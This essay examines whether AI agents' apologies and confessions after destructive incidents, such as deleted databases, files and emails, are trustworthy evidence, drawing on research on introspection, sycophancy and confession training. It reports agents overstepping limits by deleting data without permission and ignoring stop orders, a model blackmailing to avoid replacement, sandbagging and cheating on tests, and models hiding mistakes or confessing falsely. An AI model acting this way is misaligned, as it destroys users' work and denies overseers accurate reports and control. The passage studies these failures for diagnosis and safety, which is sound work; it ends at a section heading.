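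Some researchers doubt that this is introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that differences between two models' training data or built-in tendencies could alone make one look better at predicting itself. Song and colleagues, whose work Lindsey summarises, found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what that similarity would produce.

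*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different problem. A model could succeed by simulating itself, working out what it would answer and then reading off the property it was asked about. That may be enough to predict behaviour, but an agent that simulates itself after a deletion learns at most that it would run the command again, and still doesn't know why.

Studies disagree on whether models trained to explain their own behaviour do so better than other models can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how Qwen's output would change if someone altered its activations or removed part of its input. Qwen did better than Llama. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model trained to explain its own behaviour did better than an external explainer, which scored 78.5% on the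 same task. But when researchers had a Llama and a Qwen model explain each other in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), neither had a consistent advantage on its own behaviour. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whose behaviour it was.

These positive results come from models that were specially trained to report on themselves, and an ordinary coding agent may never have had that training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about models without it. The study tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered short questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answers. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer if one or two details changed. If an explanation gives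 the real basis for an answer, reading it should improve the predictor's guesses.

They measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, a predictor that goes from 80% to 84% has made up 4 of the 20 points it was missing, a gain of 20%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. So for questions like these, a model's explanations of itself included some information that an outsider could not have given.

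However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were misleading enough that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that it was following the principle.

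An agent explaining a deletion is also in a different situation from the models that Mayne and colleagues studied. They asked about judgments that a model makes by some fairly stable rule, and the gain shows that the model can partly state that rule. "I panicked" describes a single lapse and gives no indication of what the agent would have done in different circumstances, so it would be of little use to a predictor.

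Karvonen and colleagues demonstrate a more useful kind of explanation. Their software finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to see which changes stop it. In one case, a model invented a file name when calling a tool. The software traced this to an instruction to reply with "NO other text". When that line was removed, the model reported that the file was missing. Another model, Gemma-3-27B, misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the function's parameters. In both cases the cause was in the prompt. An agent asked to explain an accident it caused could easily overlook such a cause and give a more dramatic one.

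### What "panicked" could mean

None of this research can settle whether the Replit agent felt panic. The agent may have meant only that it acted hastily, and a log could support that claim by showing that it ran the command as soon as it found the database empty, without checking anything else. But then "I panicked" would only describe the sequence of commands, and the user still wouldn't know what caused it.

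The word "panicked" might also refer to an internal state that does some of what panic does in people, such as making rash action more likely. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in April 2026, showed that models have states of roughly this kind. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions, which left a pattern for each one.

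The patterns respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" one weaker as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message hardly changed. The "afraid" pattern also made words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely, and is probably the study's closest match to what the Replit agent described.

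The patterns also influence behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional firm. The scenario reveals to the model that the firm is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" pattern to its activations raised that rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it.

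The researchers also set coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern strengthened after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. When the researchers strengthened the pattern themselves, the model cheated more often. A coding agent that finds an empty database where it expected a full one might conceivably enter a similar state.

That does not show that Replit's agent was in such a state. Nobody has published measurements of its activations, and the models it ran on are older than the one in the study. The experiments also show only that a pattern can make some behaviour more frequent, not what caused a particular act. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes chose blackmail even when nobody had added the desperation pattern.

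The agent's wording is also not a reliable sign of its state. When the researchers reduced the "calm" pattern, the model cheated and its text filled with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. An agent could therefore delete a database in a state resembling desperation and leave a record that shows no sign of it.

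To learn anything about the deletion, an investigator would also need the agent's activations from when it wrote the command. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text that the model is reading or about to write, and do not persist as a mood. A strong "afraid" pattern while the agent was writing "I panicked" would have been unsurprising, because the sentence is about panic.

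Even then, finding the pattern would not prove that it affected the agent's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's activations and found that none of them helped another model predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour. One tool's written descriptions of activations explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the effects the researchers had confirmed. To test the panic explanation properly, someone would have to replay the session many times on a copy of the app, suppress the pattern just before the command and see whether the agent still ran the command. Lemkin could not do this because it requires access to the model's internals.

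### Showing the log to a second model

Users can run a simpler version of Mayne and colleagues' comparison by giving the log to a model from another developer, asking it why the agent ran the command, and checking whether its explanation differs from the agent's. The log should stop before the accusation and the confession, or the second model may just repeat them. Both models should answer the same neutrally worded question several times, because a model's answers vary between attempts. A fresh copy of the agent's own model would be a poor choice for the second model because it would share whatever knowledge of itself the original had.

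If another model reading the log gives the same explanation as the agent, the agent has probably told the user nothing that wasn't already in the log. The explanation may still be correct, since an outsider can sometimes find the real cause in the log, such as a misleading error message. But the agreement doesn't confirm it, because both models learned from similar text and may have picked up the same clichés about why people make mistakes.

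If the explanations differ, the user can first check whether the agent had seen something the log left out, such as a file of standing instructions. If it had, the difference comes from the missing text, not from introspection. If it hadn't, the user can turn each explanation into a prediction and test it on a disposable copy of the project. These tests take a long time to run. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt, and an agent's session takes far longer to repeat than a single reply.

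In the Replit case, a second model would probably point, as the agent did, to Drizzle's message that there were no changes to make. Anyone with a copy of the project could remove that message and count how often the agent still ran the command. The panic explanation can't be tested the same way because no single line corresponds to it. The closest test would be to rewrite the parts of the conversation that might alarm a person, such as the warnings in capitals, and count again. If the agent then ran the command less often, the user would know that the wording of the warnings mattered, which is more specific and useful than anything in the confession.

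## Why agents accept blame so readily

Even when an agent can't determine why it ran a command, it will often accept blame without hesitation. Pressure from the user can cause this, as can training that gives a model a conscientious character. The conversation may also contribute, because a model tends to continue in the style of what it has already written. Recent cases show signs of each influence, but it is rarely possible to separate them.

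### Two messages to a law professor

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* describes the screenshot he later posted on X. Claude had written that it had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023 "by accident, and they are not restored". It also said that it had found one wrong page reference but had not yet edited the notes, and that Baude might be able to restore the files from Dropbox. Baude replied "WTF", and Claude wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness".

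The first message is close to an ideal report. In it, the agent told Baude which files were missing, described them as not restored rather than lost for good, and said where a copy might exist. The advice was sound, since Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* confirms that he recovered everything through Dropbox.

Claude's second message gave Baude no new facts about the files. It replaced "by accident" with a cause and a verdict, though Baude had written only "WTF" in between. Claude may have reviewed its commands before answering, but neither report mentions a check. Claude also took "WTF" for anger, when Baude may only have been startled.

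Nobody has published the cause of the deletion. Kiến Thức's *Giáo sư mất cả năm giáo án*, a Vietnamese report, notes that the version of Claude and the extent of its access to the professor's files also remain unclear. Both "accident" and "carelessness" could describe a badly written path in a script or a misread instruction, so neither word helps to identify the cause.

One exchange can't prove that the swearing made the agent contrite. Someone with a copy of the session could replay it many times, replacing the swearing with "Thanks, I'll restore them" in half the runs, and compare how often the agent called itself careless with each reply.

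### Agreement under pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the standard demonstration, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked the assistants of the time factual questions, then told them the answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. The assistants often gave up a correct answer and admitted a mistake they had not made.

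Training can reward this behaviour. Developers use people's ratings to adjust their models, and people tend to rate agreement highly. According to a post by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, OpenAI had to tone down a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their delusions. The company attributed this to how it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

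Models sometimes make false confessions, admitting to acts or faults that were not their own, even without pressure. This goes further than changing an answer to a quiz question. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked several models plain yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and habits. Llama-3.3-70B, an older Meta model that had not been trained to have any, said that it had a hidden objective, but when asked a separate question, it said that it did not have a secret objective.

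The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, then asked about four specific traits, such as fabricating academic citations. For each trait, they put 40 questions to models that had not been trained to have it.

| Trait the model falsely admitted | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Avoiding requests that could harm animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
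| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

The two Qwen models are newer and more capable than the Llama model, and their low rates suggest that developers can largely avoid this kind of false confession. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, because Google's Gemma 3 27B, also an older model, made no false admissions on a set of eleven questions about deliberately doing badly on tests, while Llama-3.3-70B made three.

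An agent that has just deleted something can usually check its commands, whereas a model asked about a trait has nothing to look up. The agent's admission of the act should therefore be more reliable than the figures for Llama suggest. Its admission of carelessness is more like an admission of a trait, because nothing in the context shows whether it was careless.

A true admission can still be poor evidence. Let $D$ mean that the agent caused the damage and $A$ that it admits to having done so. An admission changes the odds that the agent did it as follows:

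$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(\text{not } D \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose an agent admits to 95% of the damage it causes, and the user initially thinks it equally likely that the agent or something else was to blame. If the agent would also admit to 2.5% of the damage it did not cause, its admission raises the probability that it was to blame from 50% to about 97%. With a false-admission rate of 20%, the probability rises to about 83%. If an angry accusation pushes that rate to 90%, the probability rises only to about 51%. The 2.5% and 20% rates come from the table and the 90% rate is invented. They only give a sense of scale, because the actual rate depends on the agent and the accusation.

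### What OpenClaw remembered

An agent can also take the content of its admission from the wording of the accusation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an executive at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent she ran on a Mac mini, to look through her inbox. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the shortening of a long session, and she says this "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting and archiving emails by the hundred.

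Yue could not use her phone to stop the agent and had to run to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports the exchange that followed. She reminded the agent that she had asked it to do nothing until she approved, and asked, "do you remember that?" It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

If Yue is right about the compaction, her instruction was missing from the agent's context while it deleted the emails, and her question put it back. The agent could then correctly state, from her message and the record of commands, that the instruction existed and that the deletions broke it. But "I remember", the answer her question prompted, implies that the agent knowingly broke the instruction, which contradicts Yue's explanation.

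Her explanation may be wrong. Unless she read the summary that the compaction produced, she was inferring its contents from the agent's behaviour. The summary may have kept some version of the instruction, in which case "I remember" was accurate. A lost instruction also does not explain everything in her screenshots. Willison describes her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and ordering the agent to stop twice more by 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. Perhaps the harness held her messages until the agent had finished. Otherwise, the model received three new orders and did not follow them, which compaction would not excuse.

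The summary and a log of when each message reached the model would resolve most of this. Yue could also have asked the agent what instructions it had about deleting emails, without repeating them herself. If the agent had recited the rule, that would have shown it still had it, whereas finding no such rule would have supported her account.

### Training an agent to own its mistakes

Pressure cannot explain an admission made before anyone has complained. Baude's first message was one such admission, and Futurism reports another. Nick Davidov, a developer, had asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Claude wrote, "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important", and explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on what Claude took to be a separate, empty folder, deleting the directory that held nearly two decades of family photographs. The screenshot seems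 to open with the admission, so Davidov may not have asked for one.

Anthropic wants Claude to behave roughly this way. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it hopes to give the model, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic. A model that followed both would tell users promptly about damage without groveling. Claude's first message to Baude fits that description better than its second.

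It is hard to tell how much of an agent's contrition comes from documents like these. The Replit agent denounced itself in July 2025, so the 2026 constitution cannot be the reason. Models also learn from much human writing in which people apologise for breaking things, and a model might do the same without any character training. A clean test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the guidance about mistakes and one without, and have both report the same accident.

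The cases suggest that an apologetic character doesn't always produce a dramatic confession. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent responded to that loss with "Sorry, typo". Many users would find that too little. The long, tormented confessions are the ones people share, so they may be less typical than the news coverage makes them seem.

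A model may also be more likely to express guilt when it is writing about itself. When Claude diagnosed the wiped Mac from a log, it called the command "catastrophic". But in the passage Willison quotes, it wrote that the other instance had "accidentally" included the home directory, and it did not apologise. Claude also described its deletion of Baude's files as an accident at first, and as carelessness only after he reacted. The two conversations differed in other ways, and the owner of the Mac may have wanted only a diagnosis.

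### Goedecke's case against forcing an admission

In *Do not yell at the language model*, a post written a few days after the Replit story spread, Goedecke advises against making a model dwell on its errors. He argues that a model has to maintain some idea of the kind of person who would write its side of a conversation. Developers fix much of that persona during training, but the conversation can still shift it, especially through the model's own messages. If the model has already called the user "bro", it will probably do so again. In the same way, he argues, a visible mistake shifts the persona from a competent assistant towards an incompetent one, and forcing the model to admit the mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

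He recommends correcting the model matter-of-factly and moving on. Starting a new conversation may be better, and the best option, if the software allows it, is to go back and rewrite the user's message just before the mistake.

Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter and asked it to score its own actions. Goedecke also claims that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent until it admitted to making everything up, but he inferred this by "reading between the lines" of Lemkin's complaints that the agent was lying. The inference is plausible, but Lemkin did not publish enough of his prompts for anyone to confirm it.

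*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes in a conversation lead to more mistakes. The researchers gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers changed the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even when it started from a wrong total.

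Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, presumably because long conversations are harder for models. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and making a model larger did not remove it. Their explanation is simpler than Goedecke's and needs no persona. A model that has learned to predict likely text will predict more errors after a passage full of errors.

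That is good support for Goedecke's claim about mistakes, but the planted errors did not affect models that reasoned in writing before they answered. Many current agents work this way, so his warning may apply to them only weakly, if at all. But adding small numbers is very different from repairing software, where a confused history could mislead even a model that reasons carefully.

The experiment has less bearing on the advice in Goedecke's title. By the time a user starts yelling, the mistake is already in the context, whether or not the agent admits to it. Testing whether a forced admission makes things worse would require comparing two histories with the same mistake, one followed by a calm correction and the other by an accusation and a confession. Sinha and colleagues instead compared histories with more and fewer mistakes. Their result supports starting a new conversation or rewriting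 the message, because both remove the mistake from the context, but it can't show that a confession does harm.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested corrections on only one small model, Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning turned off. The model had to number each record in a long series. At about the hundredth record, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's own previous line, and in all 20 runs the model carried on counting from the false number. When Serval began each later message with the last valid count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. Serval repeated the reminder every time, so a single correction might not have been enough.

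Adding one to the previous number is about the simplest way a model can follow its own history, and it involves no change of persona. But it points to a danger in forced confessions that Goedecke does not discuss. If an agent under pressure writes something false, such as that it has destroyed every backup, it may base its later plans on that statement. In Serval's experiment, briefly stating the correct value fixed the problem, which is fairly close to Goedecke's advice to correct the model and move on.

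Longer additions to the prompt sometimes caused errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in every run, which it had never done without the block. When Serval repeated the full rules before each record, every run contained an error within 25 steps in recognising records the model had already seen. A larger model might cope with the extra text, but these results give users little reason to expect that pasting the rules in again, or demanding a page of apology, will make an agent more reliable.

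### Changing the culprit in the log

Most published confessions concern damage that the agent really did cause, so they can't show how easily it would confess to something it hadn't done. A test with an edited log could. Suppose someone takes the record of a session like Lemkin's and changes only one entry, so that a person types the destructive command in a separate window and the agent sees only the result. They then ask the agent, "Why did you delete the database?" The accusation is false, and the log contains everything the agent needs to reject it.

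| The agent's answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A person ran the command | The agent checks accusations against the record, so its admission in the real case has some value as evidence |
| It deleted the database because it panicked | The accusation is enough to produce both the guilt and the motive, so neither is good evidence in the real case |
| A person ran the command, but the agent is sorry for not preventing it | The contrition does not depend on having done the act, though it may be fair if the agent had recommended the command |
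| It cannot tell who ran the command | The agent is being cautious, or the edit left the record ambiguous |

The first answer would show that the agent had read carefully, not that it remembered its own actions, because it would have only the edited text to work from. Careful reading is still the skill that matters most when someone asks the agent what happened.

An investigator would need many runs, some with the accusing question and others with a neutral one, such as "What happened to the database?" If the agent confessed falsely only when accused, pressure would be the most likely cause. False confessions in reply to the neutral question would suggest a general habit of taking responsibility for whatever goes wrong in a session. Testing Goedecke's idea would require another version, in which the agent has already apologised at length for an earlier, unrelated mistake. If false confessions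 became more common, that would be a direct sign that one admission encourages another.

Researchers could also try the opposite edit, making the log show a command that a person typed as the agent's own. Lindsey's model usually disowned a word that he had forced into its reply, so an agent might sometimes disown the planted command. The denial would be correct, but a user who trusted the log would probably think the agent was lying.

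The method has been used before. Sinha and colleagues planted false sums in a model's history, and Serval planted a false count, but both studies measured what the model did next and did not ask it to account for the error.

The same situation occasionally arises by accident in ordinary use. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping out uncommitted changes to a project, then found that the cause was "a bug in a tool I built". The tool was running on the same machine and reset the project folder each time it checked for updates. An agent that apologised for those resets would have sounded honest and sent the developer looking in the wrong place. One reader pointed out that it would have been quicker to turn Claude off for ten minutes and see whether the changes kept disappearing.

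## Models trained to confess

Researchers have rarely measured how often agents' apologies to angry users are accurate. Some have tried to make admissions more reliable by training models to confess and then comparing the confessions with what the models did. The best-known attempt is described in a paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, which the company summarised in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The paper makes the strongest case so far that a model's admission can be evidence, although its confessions cover much less than the Replit agent's did.

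### A second answer with its own reward

OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The method adds a second response after the first:

1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer on correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
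2. A system message, which comes from whoever runs the model and not from the user, asks for a confession report.
3. The model lists every instruction, constraint and objective that its answer should have met, including unstated ones.
4. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, and explains why.
5. It lists anything it was unsure about, such as an ambiguous instruction or a difficult judgment call.
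6. A separate grader scores the report on its completeness, its accuracy and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

In OpenAI's published example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that exact counts would be hard. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its report, it marked the word-count instruction as not met and gave the first sentence as an example.

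A report like this on the Replit deletion would have listed the rule against changes without permission, marked it as broken and cited the command. It might also have noted, as an uncertainty, that the database already appeared empty. The format does not include claims of panic or a severity score out of 100.

### Why the truth should be easier

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they don't expect a model to learn to fool the second grader as well. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. When the model writes its report, however, it chooses between admitting the trick and denying it.

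Let $h$ be the probability that the grader accepts a true admission and $d$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty pays better on average whenever

$$h > d.$$

Barak and colleagues expect $h$ to be high because a model that has cheated can point to the line of code where it did so. The grader then only has to check that line, which is easier than searching the whole answer for faults. The model also keeps whatever reward it got by cheating, so it loses nothing by confessing.

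But the inequality can go the other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault is so subtle that the grader accepts 99% of denials, and so hard to explain that it accepts only 95% of true admissions. The model then does better by denying the fault. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training based only on a model's behaviour cannot directly reward the answers the model believes. Honesty may still earn the most reward if the grader's mistakes are random, but a model can learn to exploit mistakes that follow a pattern. OpenAI's method doesn't require the grader to establish for certain whether the model complied, which makes the method practical for ordinary tasks but also exposes the grader to this problem.

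OpenAI tested the argument on word-count tasks, using a weaker model to grade both the answers and the reports. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with false counts in brackets. Yet the reports became more accurate as training went on, until the model was admitting nearly every miscount. This is good evidence that $h$ exceeds $d$ when a grader can easily confirm the fault once someone points it out. A forbidden command in a log is probably that kind of fault. An agent's carelessness is much harder to confirm, and we can learn little from the experiment about admissions of carelessness.

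### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That figure is a share of all test cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of its misbehaviour that it hid was higher. For example, a model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and hid half of them would score 5%.

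*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research from DeepLearning.AI, gives some of the individual results. There were twelve tests, covering such things as following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, and an impossible request for a script that takes almost no time to run. In eleven of them, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. Five tests looked for hallucination, meaning that the model made things up, and produced these combined results:

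| | Admitted hallucinating | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Model did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the rest. As reported, they imply that the model left about 7% of its hallucinations unreported (2.9 out of 42.1) and falsely admitted to hallucinating in about 21% of the cases where it had not (11.0 out of 53.2). False confessions were therefore more common in these tests than unreported hallucinations. OpenAI describes errors in confessions as typically benign and the result of honest confusion, but a false confession could still mislead someone investigating a lost database.

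Almost all the unreported failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. As VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* points out, a model can't confess to inventing a fact that it believes is true. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents honestly reported a tool failure when their input stated it, and that most of the fabrication came when the input did not. If Gupta was right that Gemini CLI missed a failed `mkdir` command, confession training alone would probably not have helped.

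Models trained to confess may also report their motives less reliably than their actions. Some tests gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one confession that VentureBeat quotes, the model wrote, "The user wanted correct answers, but we sabotaged half of them." But when Barak and colleagues examined a newer training run, the confession rate on their sandbagging test appeared to have fallen. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to avoid a score above 50%, which would have stopped its deployment.

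It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective, where before it might have said it was unsure. But GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and the tests gave it more incentive to misbehave than to lie about it afterwards, so it may simply have become more thorough. More thorough reports are useful, but they may also list more faults that aren't real.

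### Follow-up work with agents

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a cheaper method on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the model then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of the 770 examples involved agents or secret goals.

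The researchers then gave the model long tasks that came with a secret instruction, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost, or sending a user's location to an outside address. They also told it to keep the instruction confidential. When they asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. The retrained model nearly always did, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the cases without a secret instruction.

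Surprisingly, much of the honesty carried over from school questions, but the model was admitting that it had received an instruction, whether or not it had carried it out. It succeeded at the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. After a deletion, users usually know what they told the agent to do and need to know what it did. Li and colleagues cite the Replit agent as one that lied about deleting a database, but it could have been mistaken when it first said that something must have cleared the data.

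The training worked best when the model admitted its own errors. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained it only to admit errors they had placed in the conversation, or when they used hard questions and the "honest" admission contradicted what the model believed. The training therefore seems to make a model more willing to report its beliefs, which helps a user only if those beliefs are right. As a side effect, the model obeyed the system's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%.

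*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes agents trained to send an alert while they are behaving deceptively, rather than confess afterward. The training reduced the number of undetected harmful acts, even when nobody had told the agents to misbehave. However, an agent that deletes files by mistake would have no deception to report.

The only independent replication of OpenAI's method seems to be a small, unreviewed one by Abhishu. Moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post describing it. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, became more honest about its word counts over 100 training steps. But Abhishu had to prompt the model into writing false counts, and scored its reports with a program that counted the words correctly. The replication therefore doesn't test OpenAI's claim that honesty can improve under a grader that is easy to fool. When Abhishu made untrained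 models number every word before reporting, most of their false reports disappeared, which suggests that they had failed to check their work and were not hiding anything.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any released model was trained to confess. It describes a different safeguard for GPT-6 Astra, a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. Concealment remains a problem in recent models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes instructing its later selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found the pattern in about 2% of the model's internal summaries, and much less often in Astra's. Even a model well trained to confess could repeat invented data from such a summary in its confession.

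### Trained reports and ordinary contrition

OpenAI's model writes its report when a system message asks for one, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most published confessions from agents came after a loss, and often after an accusation. A routine request puts less pressure on the model. It also produces reports in which the model finds no fault, which researchers need to measure how often it confesses falsely.

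The report must also cover each instruction and explain each verdict, whereas an apology has no required contents. Such requirements can reduce false claims even without special training. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks where a tool had failed, and people checked 3,600 of their responses. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline prompt and in 9.3% under a prompt that stressed transparency. With an "evidence contract", which presumably made them tie their claims to evidence, the rate was 0.8%. A user whose agent has just deleted something could similarly ask it to list its instructions, say whether it followed each one, and give the command or output that shows it.

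The third difference is reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how admissions change when training rewards only success at the task. They took a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that already admitted some of its failures, and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in 20 separate runs. By the end, the share of puzzles it solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, they saved the model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later responses. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

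Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied as widely as admissions did when nothing in training determined when to use it, but became almost perfectly consistent once the researchers tied it to a marker in the prompt. Most of these models were far smaller than the ones behind commercial agents, although admission rates also varied widely in a 32-billion-parameter model. An agent's readiness to confess may therefore depend partly on chance details of training that neither its user nor its developer knows about.

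Agents can also mention a fault in an ordinary report without admitting that it is one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and identified 681 runs in which an agent had cheated. In 291 of them (42.7%), the agent described the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A format that requires a separate answer about each instruction should make that harder.

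The last difference is that OpenAI could compare its model's confessions with known misbehaviour, because it had designed the tests to detect that misbehaviour. Nobody seems to have published comparable error rates for apologies after real accidents. OpenAI's figures can't substitute for them, because they come from a specially trained model whose confessions each cover a single answer, not a session that may contain hundreds of commands.

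### A worked example

An admission is weaker evidence when an agent often admits to things it did not do, and also when misbehaviour is rare. To see the effect of rarity, let $p$ be the share of answers in which the model misbehaves, $r$ the share of misbehaviour it admits and $f$ the share of good answers for which it makes a false admission. The share of admissions that are true is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

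In the hallucination tests, $r \approx 93\%$ and $f \approx 21\%$. The table applies these values to 1,000 answers. The first row uses the misbehaviour rate from the tests, and the other two use assumed misbehaviour rates. The calculation assumes that $r$ and $f$ stay the same when misbehaviour is rarer, which nobody has shown.

| Share of answers with misbehaviour | True admissions | False admissions | Share of admissions that are true |
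|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (in the tests) | 411 | 115 | 78% |
| 10% (assumed) | 93 | 186 | 33% |
| 1% (assumed) | 9 | 205 | 4% |

OpenAI designed its tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the lower rates are probably closer to everyday use. At 1%, 96% of admissions would be false. Reports without an admission would be much more reliable, since fewer than one in 1,000 would leave out a fault. If $f$ were only 1%, the highest rate Li and colleagues found for their quite different question, about half of the admissions would be true.

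When a user finds a database empty, the agent is a likely culprit before it writes anything. If the chance that it was responsible is 80%, the same error rates would make about 95% of admissions true. That share would be lower if being accused made agents more likely to confess falsely.

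## How a confession differs from an incident report

An agent's confession may do little to help people prevent a repeat, even if it is true. For that, they need an incident report, which uses records to set out the events of a failure, its contributing causes and the remedies. A contributing cause is a condition without which the damage would not have happened or would have been smaller. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026 described its own conduct fairly well, but it left out most of the conditions that made the deletion possible and the recovery slow.

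### What investigators put in a report

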